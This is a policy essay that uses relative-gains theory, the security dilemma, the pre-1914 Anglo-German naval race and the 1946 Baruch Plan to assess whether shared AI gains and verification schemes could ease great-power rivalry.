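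American opinion on China is now divided. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) survey published in January, 54 percent said the United States was becoming less powerful. YouGov's *How Americans view US-China relations* found that Americans believe, by 48 to 14 percent, that trade with China makes their country better off, and by 55 to 5 percent that it benefits China. Many therefore seem to accept that both sides gain. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* reports that 53 percent favored friendly cooperation with China, while 44 percent wanted to limit the growth of its power. The minority has more influence than its size suggests because it is concentrated in the governing party. Six in ten Republicans would cut trade with China even if prices rose, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026).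 A chapter from Japan's defense research institute, NIDS, lists the pursuit of relative gains as one of three features of the Trump administration's idea of the national interest.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the realist view in a short formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value of a deal to a state, V is the state's own gain and W is its rival's gain. k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gain, as neoliberals assume. A state with k = 1 considers each unit of its rival's lead as bad as losing a unit of its own gain.

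Reich's question gives a rough idea of k. Fast growth is worth 25 − 50k to an American, and slow growth is worth 8 − 2k, so slow growth is worth more if k is above about 0.35. People could therefore choose slow growth without being obsessed with Japan, if they minded each point of Japan's lead about a third as much as they valued a point of American growth.

The formula can also show whether abundance makes a lopsided deal acceptable. Suppose A and B both start with 100 units of resources, and a deal over AI would raise A to 1,000 and B to 1,300. A gains 900 and B gains 1,200, so the deal is worth 900 − 300k to A, and A refuses if k is above 3. Now suppose the deal would instead raise A to 1 million and B to 1.3 million. A's gain is about a thousand times larger, but so is the gap, and the limit on k rises only to about 3.3. If governments count gains in units of resources, abundance does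 almost nothing to overcome their concern about who gains more.

The result changes if governments value resources logarithmically, as Drexler assumes. A's first gain is ln 10, or 2.30, and B's is ln 13, or 2.56. The gap is 0.26, so A refuses only if k is above about 9. After the further thousandfold growth, A's gain has risen to 9.21, but the gap is still 0.26 because B still has 1.3 times as much as A. A now refuses only if k is above about 35. The table adds the formula with a ceiling, 1 − 1/*m*, used earlier for wants that people can fully satisfy.

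| How A measures gains | Limit on k when A has 1,000 and B has 1,300 | Limit on k after a further thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Units of resources | 3 | 3.3 |
| Logarithms | 9 | 35 |
| Value with a ceiling | 39 | 43,000 |

The ceiling is reasonable for food and medicine, but it poorly describes industrial leadership and military power, which were what worried Americans about Japan. The table also keeps k fixed as wealth grows, although a government that no longer has to worry about poverty might care more about its rank.

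Sharing the gains can remove the gap between the two sides, which growth alone cannot do. If B gives A 150 of its 1,300 units, both have 1,150 and A accepts whatever the value of k. The renegotiated FSX agreement was a partial remedy of this sort because it guaranteed American firms a share of the work. Transfers can satisfy a state that only wants to avoid falling behind, but not two states that both insist on being ahead. In 1990, many Americans wanted to stay ahead of Japan rather than draw level with it.

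### When force could pay

In Grieco's formula, k describes what a state wants. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, built a model in which states care only about their own gains but may still refuse a lopsided deal, because the partner could later use its larger share to attack. Concern about relative gains then comes from a state's situation rather than its preferences. If war would be too destructive to be worth starting, the concern disappears and the states can cooperate.

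The same reasoning applies in a simple example with invented numbers. A has wealth of 1,000 and B has 1,300, and the winner of a war takes everything the fighting has not destroyed. A lead in wealth brings a somewhat larger lead on the battlefield, so B would win 63 percent of the time. If war destroyed nothing, B could expect 63 percent of 2,300, or about 1,445, which is more than the 1,300 it has. B would gain by attacking, and A would be right to fear the gap. But if fighting would destroy more than about 10 percent of the combined wealth, B is better off at peace, and A can safely let B gain more.

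If both sides become a thousand times richer, the threshold is still 10 percent, because B has much more to lose in a war but also much more to gain by seizing A's wealth. Abundance would reduce the danger only if it made leaders less willing to gamble, as Drexler argues it would, or if it made war more destructive in proportion to what each side has.

According to Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Powell's work showed that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains (k) depends on its security, so k has to be explained rather than treated as a fixed trait of a country. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce rivalry over AI. Making attack harder would lower k directly, whereas wealth would lower it only if it made states safer.

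The United States and Japan were close to Powell's safest case, since war between them was hardly imaginable. Under his model, American officials therefore had little reason to care about Japan's gains, yet some plainly did. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated this point in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Bargaining power may be one such source, because a partner that is the only supplier of a vital component can drive a hard bargain without threatening force.

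The relatively mild policies toward Japan still support Powell's argument. Both his reason and Grieco's for caring who gains more apply to the United States and China, which are each preparing for a possible war with the other. American chip controls go well beyond anything Washington tried against Japan.

### Third parties

Snidal found that relative gains are less of an obstacle to cooperation when more than two states compete, and simple arithmetic shows why. If A and B make the deal that brings them 900 and 1,200, A falls 300 behind B but moves 900 ahead of every state outside the deal. Suppose there is one outsider, C, and A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. That average is 600, so A is 300 ahead and should accept the deal however much it cares about relative gains. If A refuses, B and C may make a deal without it.

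During the Cold War the Soviet Union was in C's position. A richer Japan strengthened the alliance against Moscow, so Washington had a reason to welcome Japanese growth even when Japan gained more. That reason weakened as the Soviet threat faded, and the disputes over the FSX, satellites and HDTV all peaked between 1988 and 1990. The timing fits Snidal's argument, though Japan was also at the height of its economic success in those years.

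Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. The averaging in the example treats B and C as equally worrying to A. But if C is harmless, being 900 ahead of it doesn't make A any safer, so only B counts and the limit on k is 3 again. The United States and China could each gain on dozens of smaller countries by cooperating over AI, but neither worries much about those countries.

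A research summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded projects, raises a different objection, that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which benefit states whether or not they helped provide them. If states A and B jointly develop a cure that C can copy for free, A gains no advantage over C and is still behind B. The AI benefits that are easiest to share are often public goods.

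### What institutions can add

Keohane's reply to the realists relies on institutions, meaning lasting rules and organizations such as those that govern trade. Miller quotes a 1995 article in which Keohane and Lisa Martin argue that institutions provide information, make agreements easier to reach and make commitments more credible. In their theory, states can pursue joint gains where institutions are strong, but the realists' predictions should hold where institutions are weak.

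Repeated dealings are central to this argument. In Miller's example of a prisoner's dilemma, each side loses 1 point if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each side loses 3 points if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect, so a side that expects to meet the other again has a reason to keep cooperation going. But Miller points out that if one side can eliminate the other, the later rounds never happen. A decisive strategic advantage would have the same effect.

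Miller also complains that Keohane and Martin do not explain why institutions work in some cases and not in others. The dispute between Kodak and Fuji is an example of one that worked. Kodak claimed in the 1990s that Fuji was unfairly keeping its film out of Japanese shops. The United States took the case to the new World Trade Organization, lost in 1998 and did not appeal. Both governments accepted the ruling in a dispute that might otherwise have led to retaliation. But the dispute was about photographic film, so accepting the ruling did not put either country's survival at risk.

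Miller's most radical objection, taken from R. Harrison Wagner, is that all gains worth fighting over are relative. When two states divide a territory or a market, more for one means less for the other, and any later prosperity is a result of the agreement. His example is a 1993 agreement in which China and India confirmed the existing line on their disputed border. Both countries benefited from calmer relations, but India got less territory than it wanted. The objection is a useful warning about AI, because even states that agree to create enormous wealth together still have to divide it. But it goes too far as a general claim, because states can also lose the later prosperity by failing to agree, and each has reason to avoid that.

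### Military strength as a ratio

An army's value depends on the strength of the army it may have to fight. Suppose country A has 1,000 units of resources, country B has 1,300, and each spends 5 percent on its armed forces, so A spends 50 and B spends 65. If both become a thousand times richer and spend the same share, A spends 50,000 and B spends 65,000. B's forces are still 1.3 times as large as A's, so A is no safer, even though it now spends 50 times its entire former resources on defense.

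Japan chose not to turn its wealth into arms, so trade with it did not cause this problem. Japan spent about 1 percent of its national income on defense in the 1980s, while the United States spent about 6 percent. Japanese growth therefore changed the economic balance between the two countries much more than the military one.

Growth may even leave two hostile states worse off than the ratio suggests. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a feedback loop between states that are unsure of each other's territorial aims. Each arms to deter the other, but the spending makes peace less valuable to it and fighting more tempting, which gives its rival a reason to arm further. Extra wealth spent on such an arms race adds nothing to either side's welfare or security.

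A state's security depends on more than its power relative to its rival's. To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs enough weapons left after a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. Once it has enough, it matters little if its rival has twice as many. Growth could help a poorer state reach that level. Powell (1996) also found that the risk of war depends on how closely each state's share of the benefits matches its share of power. A weaker state with a correspondingly small share of the benefits may have no reason to fight, and growth that preserves both shares would not give it one.

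But fast growth makes it harder to keep proportions the same. Suppose A and B start level and B's growth rate is a tenth higher than A's. If A grows by 2.5 percent a year and B by 2.75 percent, B is about 2.5 percent ahead after ten years. If A doubles every year while B grows by 110 percent, B is 63 percent ahead after ten years. Japan took three decades to close most of its gap with the United States, which gave both governments time to adjust. At the growth rates the argument from abundance requires, a small difference in growth could overturn the military balance within one presidency.

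## Britain and Germany before 1914: trade gains and the security dilemma

Before 1914 Germany turned much of its new industrial wealth into weapons, which Japan later chose not to do. These included a battle fleet that German planners designed for use against Britain, one of Germany's best customers. Both countries were growing richer, partly by trading with each other, but they still raced to build battleships and went to war in August 1914.

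### Trade and *The Great Illusion*

In 1913 Britain bought about £80 million of goods from Germany. It sold Germany about £40 million of its own products and about £20 million of goods imported from elsewhere. Britain took about 14 percent of German exports, more than any other country. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), John Maynard Keynes recalled that Britain had sold more to Germany than to any other country except India, and had bought more from Germany than from any other country except the United States. Lloyd's of London insured much of the German merchant fleet, and its representatives told an official inquiry before the war that they would have to pay for German ships that the Royal Navy sank.

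The English journalist Norman Angell became famous for arguing in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a modern country cannot enrich itself by conquest, because of such ties. Much of an industrial economy's wealth consists of credit and contracts, which a conqueror would destroy by trying to seize them. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German merchants and banks that relied on London for credit, and Germany would lose more than the gold was worth. If the conqueror left private property alone, its owners would keep it and ordinary Germans would gain nothing. Angell pointed out that investors did not seem to think military power made a country richer. They paid 96 for the 3 percent bonds of Belgium, which could hardly defend itself, and only 82 for those of Germany.

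Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest did not pay. The illusion was the belief that it did, and he thought war remained likely as long as statesmen held that belief. Many people wrongly remember him for claiming that war had become impossible, and even Jervis repeats this error.

Drexler's argument from abundance resembles Angell's because both writers compare what a government could gain by fighting with what it would lose. But a government that doesn't want to conquer anyone may still fear attack. Even if leaders in both countries had fully agreed with Angell, the Germans could still have worried about a British blockade and the British about a German invasion.

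### The race to build battleships

The German naval program began with laws passed in 1898 and 1900. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), the program's architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He expected the threat of such a war to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

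In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's, so Germany could compete without first matching Britain's large existing fleet. Germany planned three large ships a year and then, from 1908, four. In 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was building faster than it admitted, and the government responded by ordering eight large ships in a single year.

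According to Bönker, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (a faster type with thinner armor) in service or under construction when war broke out, and Germany had 26. *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy*, from 1914-1918-Online, counts only 37 British ships. Germany had slightly exceeded Tirpitz's ratio by that count, but was well short of it by Bönker's.

Germany could not have kept up with Britain in the naval race for long. Britain had national taxes on income and wealth, while the German central government relied on taxes on consumption and borrowed half the cost of its dreadnoughts. Germany also had to pay for a huge army. In 1913 it spent £78.3 million on its army and £23.8 million on its navy, while Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy. German shipbuilding budgets had fallen by 15 percent since 1911.

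The two navies therefore cost about £73 million in a year when trade between the two countries was worth about £140 million. The gain from this trade was much smaller than the value of the goods, because each country could have sold many of them elsewhere at a slightly lower price. If the gain was a fifth of the value, it was £28 million, far less than the navies cost.

### Why the talks failed

Both governments wanted to save money, and they talked repeatedly about building warships more slowly. In 1909 Germany offered to slow down if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any war on the European continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not promise neutrality at all, because it might then have to stand by while Germany defeated France and Russia.

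Two businessmen with much to lose from a war, the Hamburg shipping magnate Albert Ballin and the London financier Ernest Cassel, helped restart talks between the two governments. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a deal and eventually softened Germany's demand for British neutrality, so that Britain could still fight if Germany was the aggressor. Britain offered only to promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because ministers feared losing the friendship of France and Russia if they went further. Tirpitz had enough influence to block naval concessions, and Germany expanded its navy again that year.

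Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection. Britain relied on its navy and on friendly powers on the continent, while Tirpitz thought only a stronger fleet would make Britain treat Germany as an equal.

Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, made a simpler offer in March 1912 and repeated it in 1913. It was a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building any large warships. Germany would forgo three ships and Britain five. On Bönker's figures for 1914, Germany had 58 percent as many ships as Britain, and it would still have had 58 percent if both countries had added these ships. A holiday would therefore have saved the cost of eight ships without weakening either country relative to the other.

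Churchill's proposed naval holiday would have saved both countries money, but Germany turned it down. A holiday would have preserved the British lead that Tirpitz was trying to reduce, and it would have left shipyards idle. Bönker dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Maurer (2014) calls Churchill's effort remarkable and persistent, and thinks Germany would have served its own interests better by working with him. Both views may be right, because the offer suited Britain, but Germany was losing the race and could have saved money by accepting a ratio it was unlikely to improve.

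Domestic politics also made restraint difficult. Shipbuilders depended on naval orders, and the navy leagues in both countries had turned fleet reviews and ship launches into popular displays of national pride.

### How defensive measures frighten rivals

Jervis used the naval race to illustrate the security dilemma. Britain imported much of its food, so it needed a navy strong enough to keep the sea lanes open. But such a navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain. Germany faced no such danger, he said, because "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin." Jervis agreed that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but thought British leaders often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked from Germany.

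This blindness makes the dilemma worse. A government that knows its arms are for defense tends to assume its rival knows this too, so it treats the rival's objections as evidence of bad intentions. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when no one pursues them.

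Governments may also fail to consider restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the results if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

The severity of the dilemma depends first on the offense-defense balance, or whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis split this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If 50 cents is enough, an arms race slows by itself. When A adds $100 million of arms, B restores its security with $50 million, A answers with $25 million, and their combined spending levels off toward a total of $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, B adds $120 million, A answers with $144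 million, and each addition is larger than the last. The second question is whether it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful government may attack in a crisis because it fears its rival is about to.

The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that builds a fixed fortress becomes safer without making its neighbors much less safe, because a fortress can't be used to invade them. A tank, however, can be used for either defense or invasion. Jervis combines the two variables to get his four worlds.

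| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A security dilemma, but rivals can often both be secure |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

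European leaders before 1914 believed they were in the doubly dangerous world. They expected a short war that the side attacking first would probably win, so each country hurried to mobilize before the others. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that Europe could have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

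The naval race belongs in the top right cell of Jervis's table, where defence has the advantage but is hard to distinguish from offence. Jervis considered navies particularly hard to classify as one or the other. Mines, submarines and coastal guns protected fleets in port, so neither navy had much reason to strike first. When the war began, both navies prepared to defend themselves while the armies attacked.

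Rivals in that cell can often both be secure, so the security dilemma alone does not explain why the race lasted so long. Tirpitz wanted to pressure Britain as well as protect Germany. Reassurance can calm a government's fears, but it does little to stop it from arming to gain leverage.

Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Bönker concludes that it spread distrust and added to German leaders' panic about losing their place as a world power, but did not cause the decision to fight in 1914. 1914-1918-Online gives it a larger role, arguing that it helped bring Britain into a war that might otherwise have been confined to Europe.

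### Expected trade and the evidence on trade and war

Jervis thought that gains from trade are rarely if ever enough to prevent war between states with large and varied economies. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues more specifically, in a 1996 article and in his book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), that leaders care less about their current trade than about the trade they expect in the future. Trade encourages peace if they expect it to continue, but if they expect a partner to cut them off, their dependence on trade gives them a reason to seize markets and raw materials while they can.

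A state might gain 100 from trade while it continues but lose 80 if its partner ends it, because its factories have come to depend on imports. If the state is 90 percent sure that trade will continue, peace is worth 82 to it. If it is only 40 percent sure, peace is worth −8. If both the gain and the possible loss were ten times as large, peace would be worth 820 to the confident state and −80 to the fearful one. More trade therefore makes war less attractive to a confident state but more attractive to a fearful one.

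Copeland applies this theory to Germany, which depended on imported food and raw materials and feared that France, Russia and Britain would close their empires to its goods. From 1903 the British politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs that would favor trade within the empire. But British voters rejected his tariffs in 1906, German trade was still growing in 1914, and German generals in the final crisis worried mainly about Russia's growing army. The theory fits Japan in 1941 better. Japan attacked the United States, its most important trading partner, a few months after Washington cut off Japan's oil.

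Copeland's argument applies to offers to share AI. A country that runs its factories and hospitals on a rival's AI systems would gain a great deal, but could lose even more if the rival cut off access. Jervis adds that a country can demand more if it can credibly threaten to end a valuable relationship. Governments that foresee these risks may refuse to become dependent, however large the gains.

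Statistical studies of trade and war usually compare pairs of countries year by year. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that in the decades after 1950, pairs that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. Katherine Barbieri had found the opposite in 1996 for the years from 1870 to 1938, using different measures of dependence. Much of the later debate was about cause and effect, because countries that expect to fight also trade less. In 2004, Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. In 2010, Hegre, Oneal and Russett accounted more fully for the size of countries and the distance between them, and found that trade did reduce conflict.

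In 2008 the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig offered one reason why the results vary. They found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that trade with other countries made it more likely, because each could then more easily replace the other as a trading partner. Most of the evidence suggests that trade makes conflict somewhat less likely on average, but it doesn't support the idea that trade can make a serious rivalry safe.

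The First World War is weaker evidence against the idea that trade discourages war than it first appears. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the war began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose economic ties were comparatively weak. The more closely connected powers had settled several earlier crises, and joined the war largely because of their alliances.

### Drexler's way out

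In a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that AI could solve the security dilemma by moving the great powers from Jervis's most dangerous world to his most stable one. AI would design defensive systems, help states check that the systems were defensive, and make it possible to build them in enormous numbers.

People who hope for such a world usually look for weapons that favor the defense. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, calls this idea misleading because it assumes that both sides build offensive and defensive systems on a similar scale. A state can make up for defense being harder than attack by building far more defensive systems. If stopping one attacking drone takes three defensive ones and B has 100 attacking drones, A needs 300 defenders, which highly automated factories could easily produce. But B would have such factories too, and if it built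 100,000 attacking drones, A would need 300,000 defenders. Drexler's plan therefore depends on each side being able to verify that the other is not expanding its attacking forces.

*Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes structured transparency, which means revealing only the information that a particular check requires. Under this proposal, an agreement could restrict which questions inspectors may ask and how often, or delay the release of information until it has lost its tactical value. An AI system inside a secure facility could examine secret data and report only whether it had found a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union used simpler versions of this approach when they limited the number and type of inspections at missile sites and left their missile silos visible to satellites.

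In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues suggest that these technologies could let outsiders audit AI systems. *Defense-favoured coordination* describes secure AI systems as intermediaries that could handle information too sensitive for rivals to show each other. Drexler admits that large systems of this kind would be complex, could fail or be attacked, and would have to earn the trust of everyone who relied on them.

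In 1909, British fears of secret German shipbuilding led Britain to expand its own program. The two governments discussed exchanging information about their navies but never reached an agreement. Better information might have prevented that scare, though it would not have changed what Tirpitz wanted the fleet for.

The Washington naval treaties of 1922 are a better precedent for Drexler. Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. This left Japan too weak to defeat the American fleet far from home, and the American fleet without a strong base near Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." The arrangement lasted until Japan abandoned it in the 1930s. It worked partly because the Pacific is wide. Distance gives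 little protection against cyberattacks, so an agreement on AI would have to rely much more on verification.

### Whether uncertainty discourages a bid for dominance

Drexler expects defensive systems to come late. AI would first make software secure, which would make structured transparency possible. Factories would then expand greatly, and only after that could states deploy overwhelming numbers of defensive systems. He expects states to keep competing until then, but wants them to have plans ready for a late "pivot" to defense.

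Uncertainty is supposed to keep them safe in the meantime. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning. Even experts misjudge how fast AI will advance, and no government knows everything its rivals have built or stolen. His example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that penetrated important American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it. New weapons also often perform unexpectedly in war. A bid for dominance is therefore a gamble, and if one side became sure of winning, the other might attack rather than wait to lose.

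Shared gains can encourage cooperation only if states believe an agreement is available, as the payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation* show. A bid for dominance with an even chance of gaining or losing 100 is worth zero on average, so a safe agreement worth 95 is clearly better. But a state that sees no such agreement on offer, and expects to lose 50 by falling behind, will prefer the gamble. Tirpitz was close to preferring it in October 1913. With Britain still ahead and Germany moving money from the navy to the army, he wrote that Germany might have to risk everything in a war.

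Uncertainty may discourage a state from attacking but still encourage it to arm. In 1909 British leaders did not know how fast Germany was building warships, so they ordered more in case the worst reports were true. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a similar point about AI in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Neither she nor Miles Brundage expects uncertainty alone to keep the peace, but Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety to stay ahead.

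### Why AI is harder to inspect than battleships

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. They say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because two problems occur together. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine systems closely to tell them apart. But AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that close inspection would expose valuable secrets.

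Nuclear technology mostly avoids the second problem. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a power plant without learning much about the host country's army. An inspector who examined an advanced AI model might learn about its algorithms, its training data and how companies and soldiers use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

Structured transparency could reduce the risk to secrets if inspectors learned only whether a system had passed a test. It helps less with distinguishing military systems from civilian ones, because there may be no clear difference to detect. Vaynman and Volpe expect that developers could retrain some civilian systems for military use within hours. A network of drones that monitors crops, for example, could search for enemy troops with only small changes. Even a correct test result could therefore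 be out of date within hours.

A limit on battleships would have been easier to verify than a limit on AI, because dreadnoughts were easy to distinguish from merchant ships and counting them revealed little about the rest of the economy. The 1912 talks still failed because Britain and Germany could not agree on terms. Solving the verification problem for AI would therefore make an agreement possible, but would not by itself make one likely.

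### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments stop trying to limit AI itself and instead make military AI easier to recognize. They point out that political choices have made military and civilian technology easier to tell apart before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch arrangements. By the 1970s, the militaries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos at remote sites to survive an attack, while the civilian space agencies kept launching liquid-fueled rockets above ground to lift heavy loads. Observers could then tell the two apart, although nobody had planned it for their benefit.

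They suggest an AI cartel of the leading states and companies. Its members would put identifying marks in military AI systems and run them on special hardware and isolated networks. These systems would also have to produce reasoning that people could follow, and auditors would check compliance. Countries that wanted advanced military AI or security guarantees from members would have to accept the same rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and restrict sales to countries outside the system.

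Governments would benefit because they could see more of what their rivals were building, and could later choose to limit particular weapons. Companies would join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more, and some large retailers buy no other timber. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from member countries' markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, governments provide customs checks that companies could not carry out alone. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI companies to join for similar reasons, especially since governments are large customers.

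This is a more practical use of shared gains than a general promise of abundance, because members get the benefits only while they follow the rules. But a state that wanted a secret military system would leave the mark off, and finding unmarked systems would require the intrusive inspections that the cartel is meant to avoid. Companies also cannot control who adapts their open-weight models for military use.

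Vaynman and Volpe concede in a footnote that members would be tempted to cheat, and that the cartel could survive only if disguising military AI brought no large or lasting advantage and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. Most importantly, the first state to reach AGI must not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its rivals. They expect the leading powers to reach major milestones at nearly the same time, which would make cheating less tempting. If a lead of a few months could bring a decisive strategic advantage, they think no state would join.

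## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an offer neither side could trust

In 1946 many people thought the United States had an overwhelming lead over its rivals, because it alone had the atomic bomb. Its government nevertheless proposed to give up the bomb and put the technology behind it under an international agency, which would also spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949.

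### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

Early on, American officials considered trading the benefits of atomic energy for restraint. In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the retiring secretary of war, Henry Stimson, suggested a "covenant" with Moscow. The Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period that looks for lessons about AI, calls this idea poorly thought out because it included no safeguards or punishments.

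A much more detailed plan followed in March 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, had a group of consultants draft it, most prominently the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants did not think inspection alone could stop a country from secretly making bombs. They wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still do research and operate power stations, using "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs, though denaturing later proved unworkable. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with most of them if the system collapsed.

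Many people at the time expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity, new medicines and better crops. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, proposed giving the Authority a duty to promote such uses. The Authority would license research reactors, radioactive tracers and, to some extent, power production. But the industry barely existed, and nobody yet knew what its benefits would be worth. The plan asked Stalin to accept a share in it in exchange for giving up a weapon that he badly wanted and whose power everyone had seen.

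Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and made several changes to its plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, which Zaidi and Dafoe say could have included atomic attack. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His most controversial change was to stop the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China from using their UN Security Council vetoes to protect violators. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission.

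### Who would have to go first

Under Baruch's plan, countries would first agree on a treaty and set up the Authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of dangerous plants. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its remaining know-how only when this system was working, with penalties in place. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be free to go on making bombs in the meantime.

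Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made a similar criticism. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the process with little loss. Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, which would have helped American bombers find them.

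The plan carried risks for the Americans too. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, says that any plan for international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner. Baruch estimated that another country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But once the Authority had plants in many countries, a government could seize one on its own soil and have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Sharing the technology would therefore have left less time to respond to cheating.

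The United States also had a weakness to hide. In January 1946 American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven. Openness could have revealed how few bombs backed its diplomacy.

Changing the order of the steps would only have moved the risk from one side to the other. In December 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes took a proposal to Moscow. It was based on a State Department plan that allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete. Byrnes left out key passages on stages, which angered President Truman, and later had to restore them.

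### The Soviet answer and the vote

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | International control of materials and dangerous plants | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| **Existing bombs** | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
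| **Punishment** | International penalties | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | No veto to protect violators | The veto stays |
| **Peaceful benefits** | The Authority develops and licenses them | A UN committee organizes exchanges of information |

Gromyko's plan would have left the United States without its bombs before it had any reliable way to find Soviet ones. Baruch nevertheless concentrated his opposition on the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this was a mistake, because a veto could not protect a great power that broke the treaty. The other powers could still go to war against it. Abolishing the veto would have removed a legal obstacle, but punishing the violator would still have required a war.

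At the end of December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions effectively blocked the plan, which could not work without the Soviet Union. OSTI's *International Control* reports that the Soviet government objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and it calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. In 1953, the United States returned to sharing peaceful atomic technology through Atoms for Peace.

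### Whether either side meant to agree

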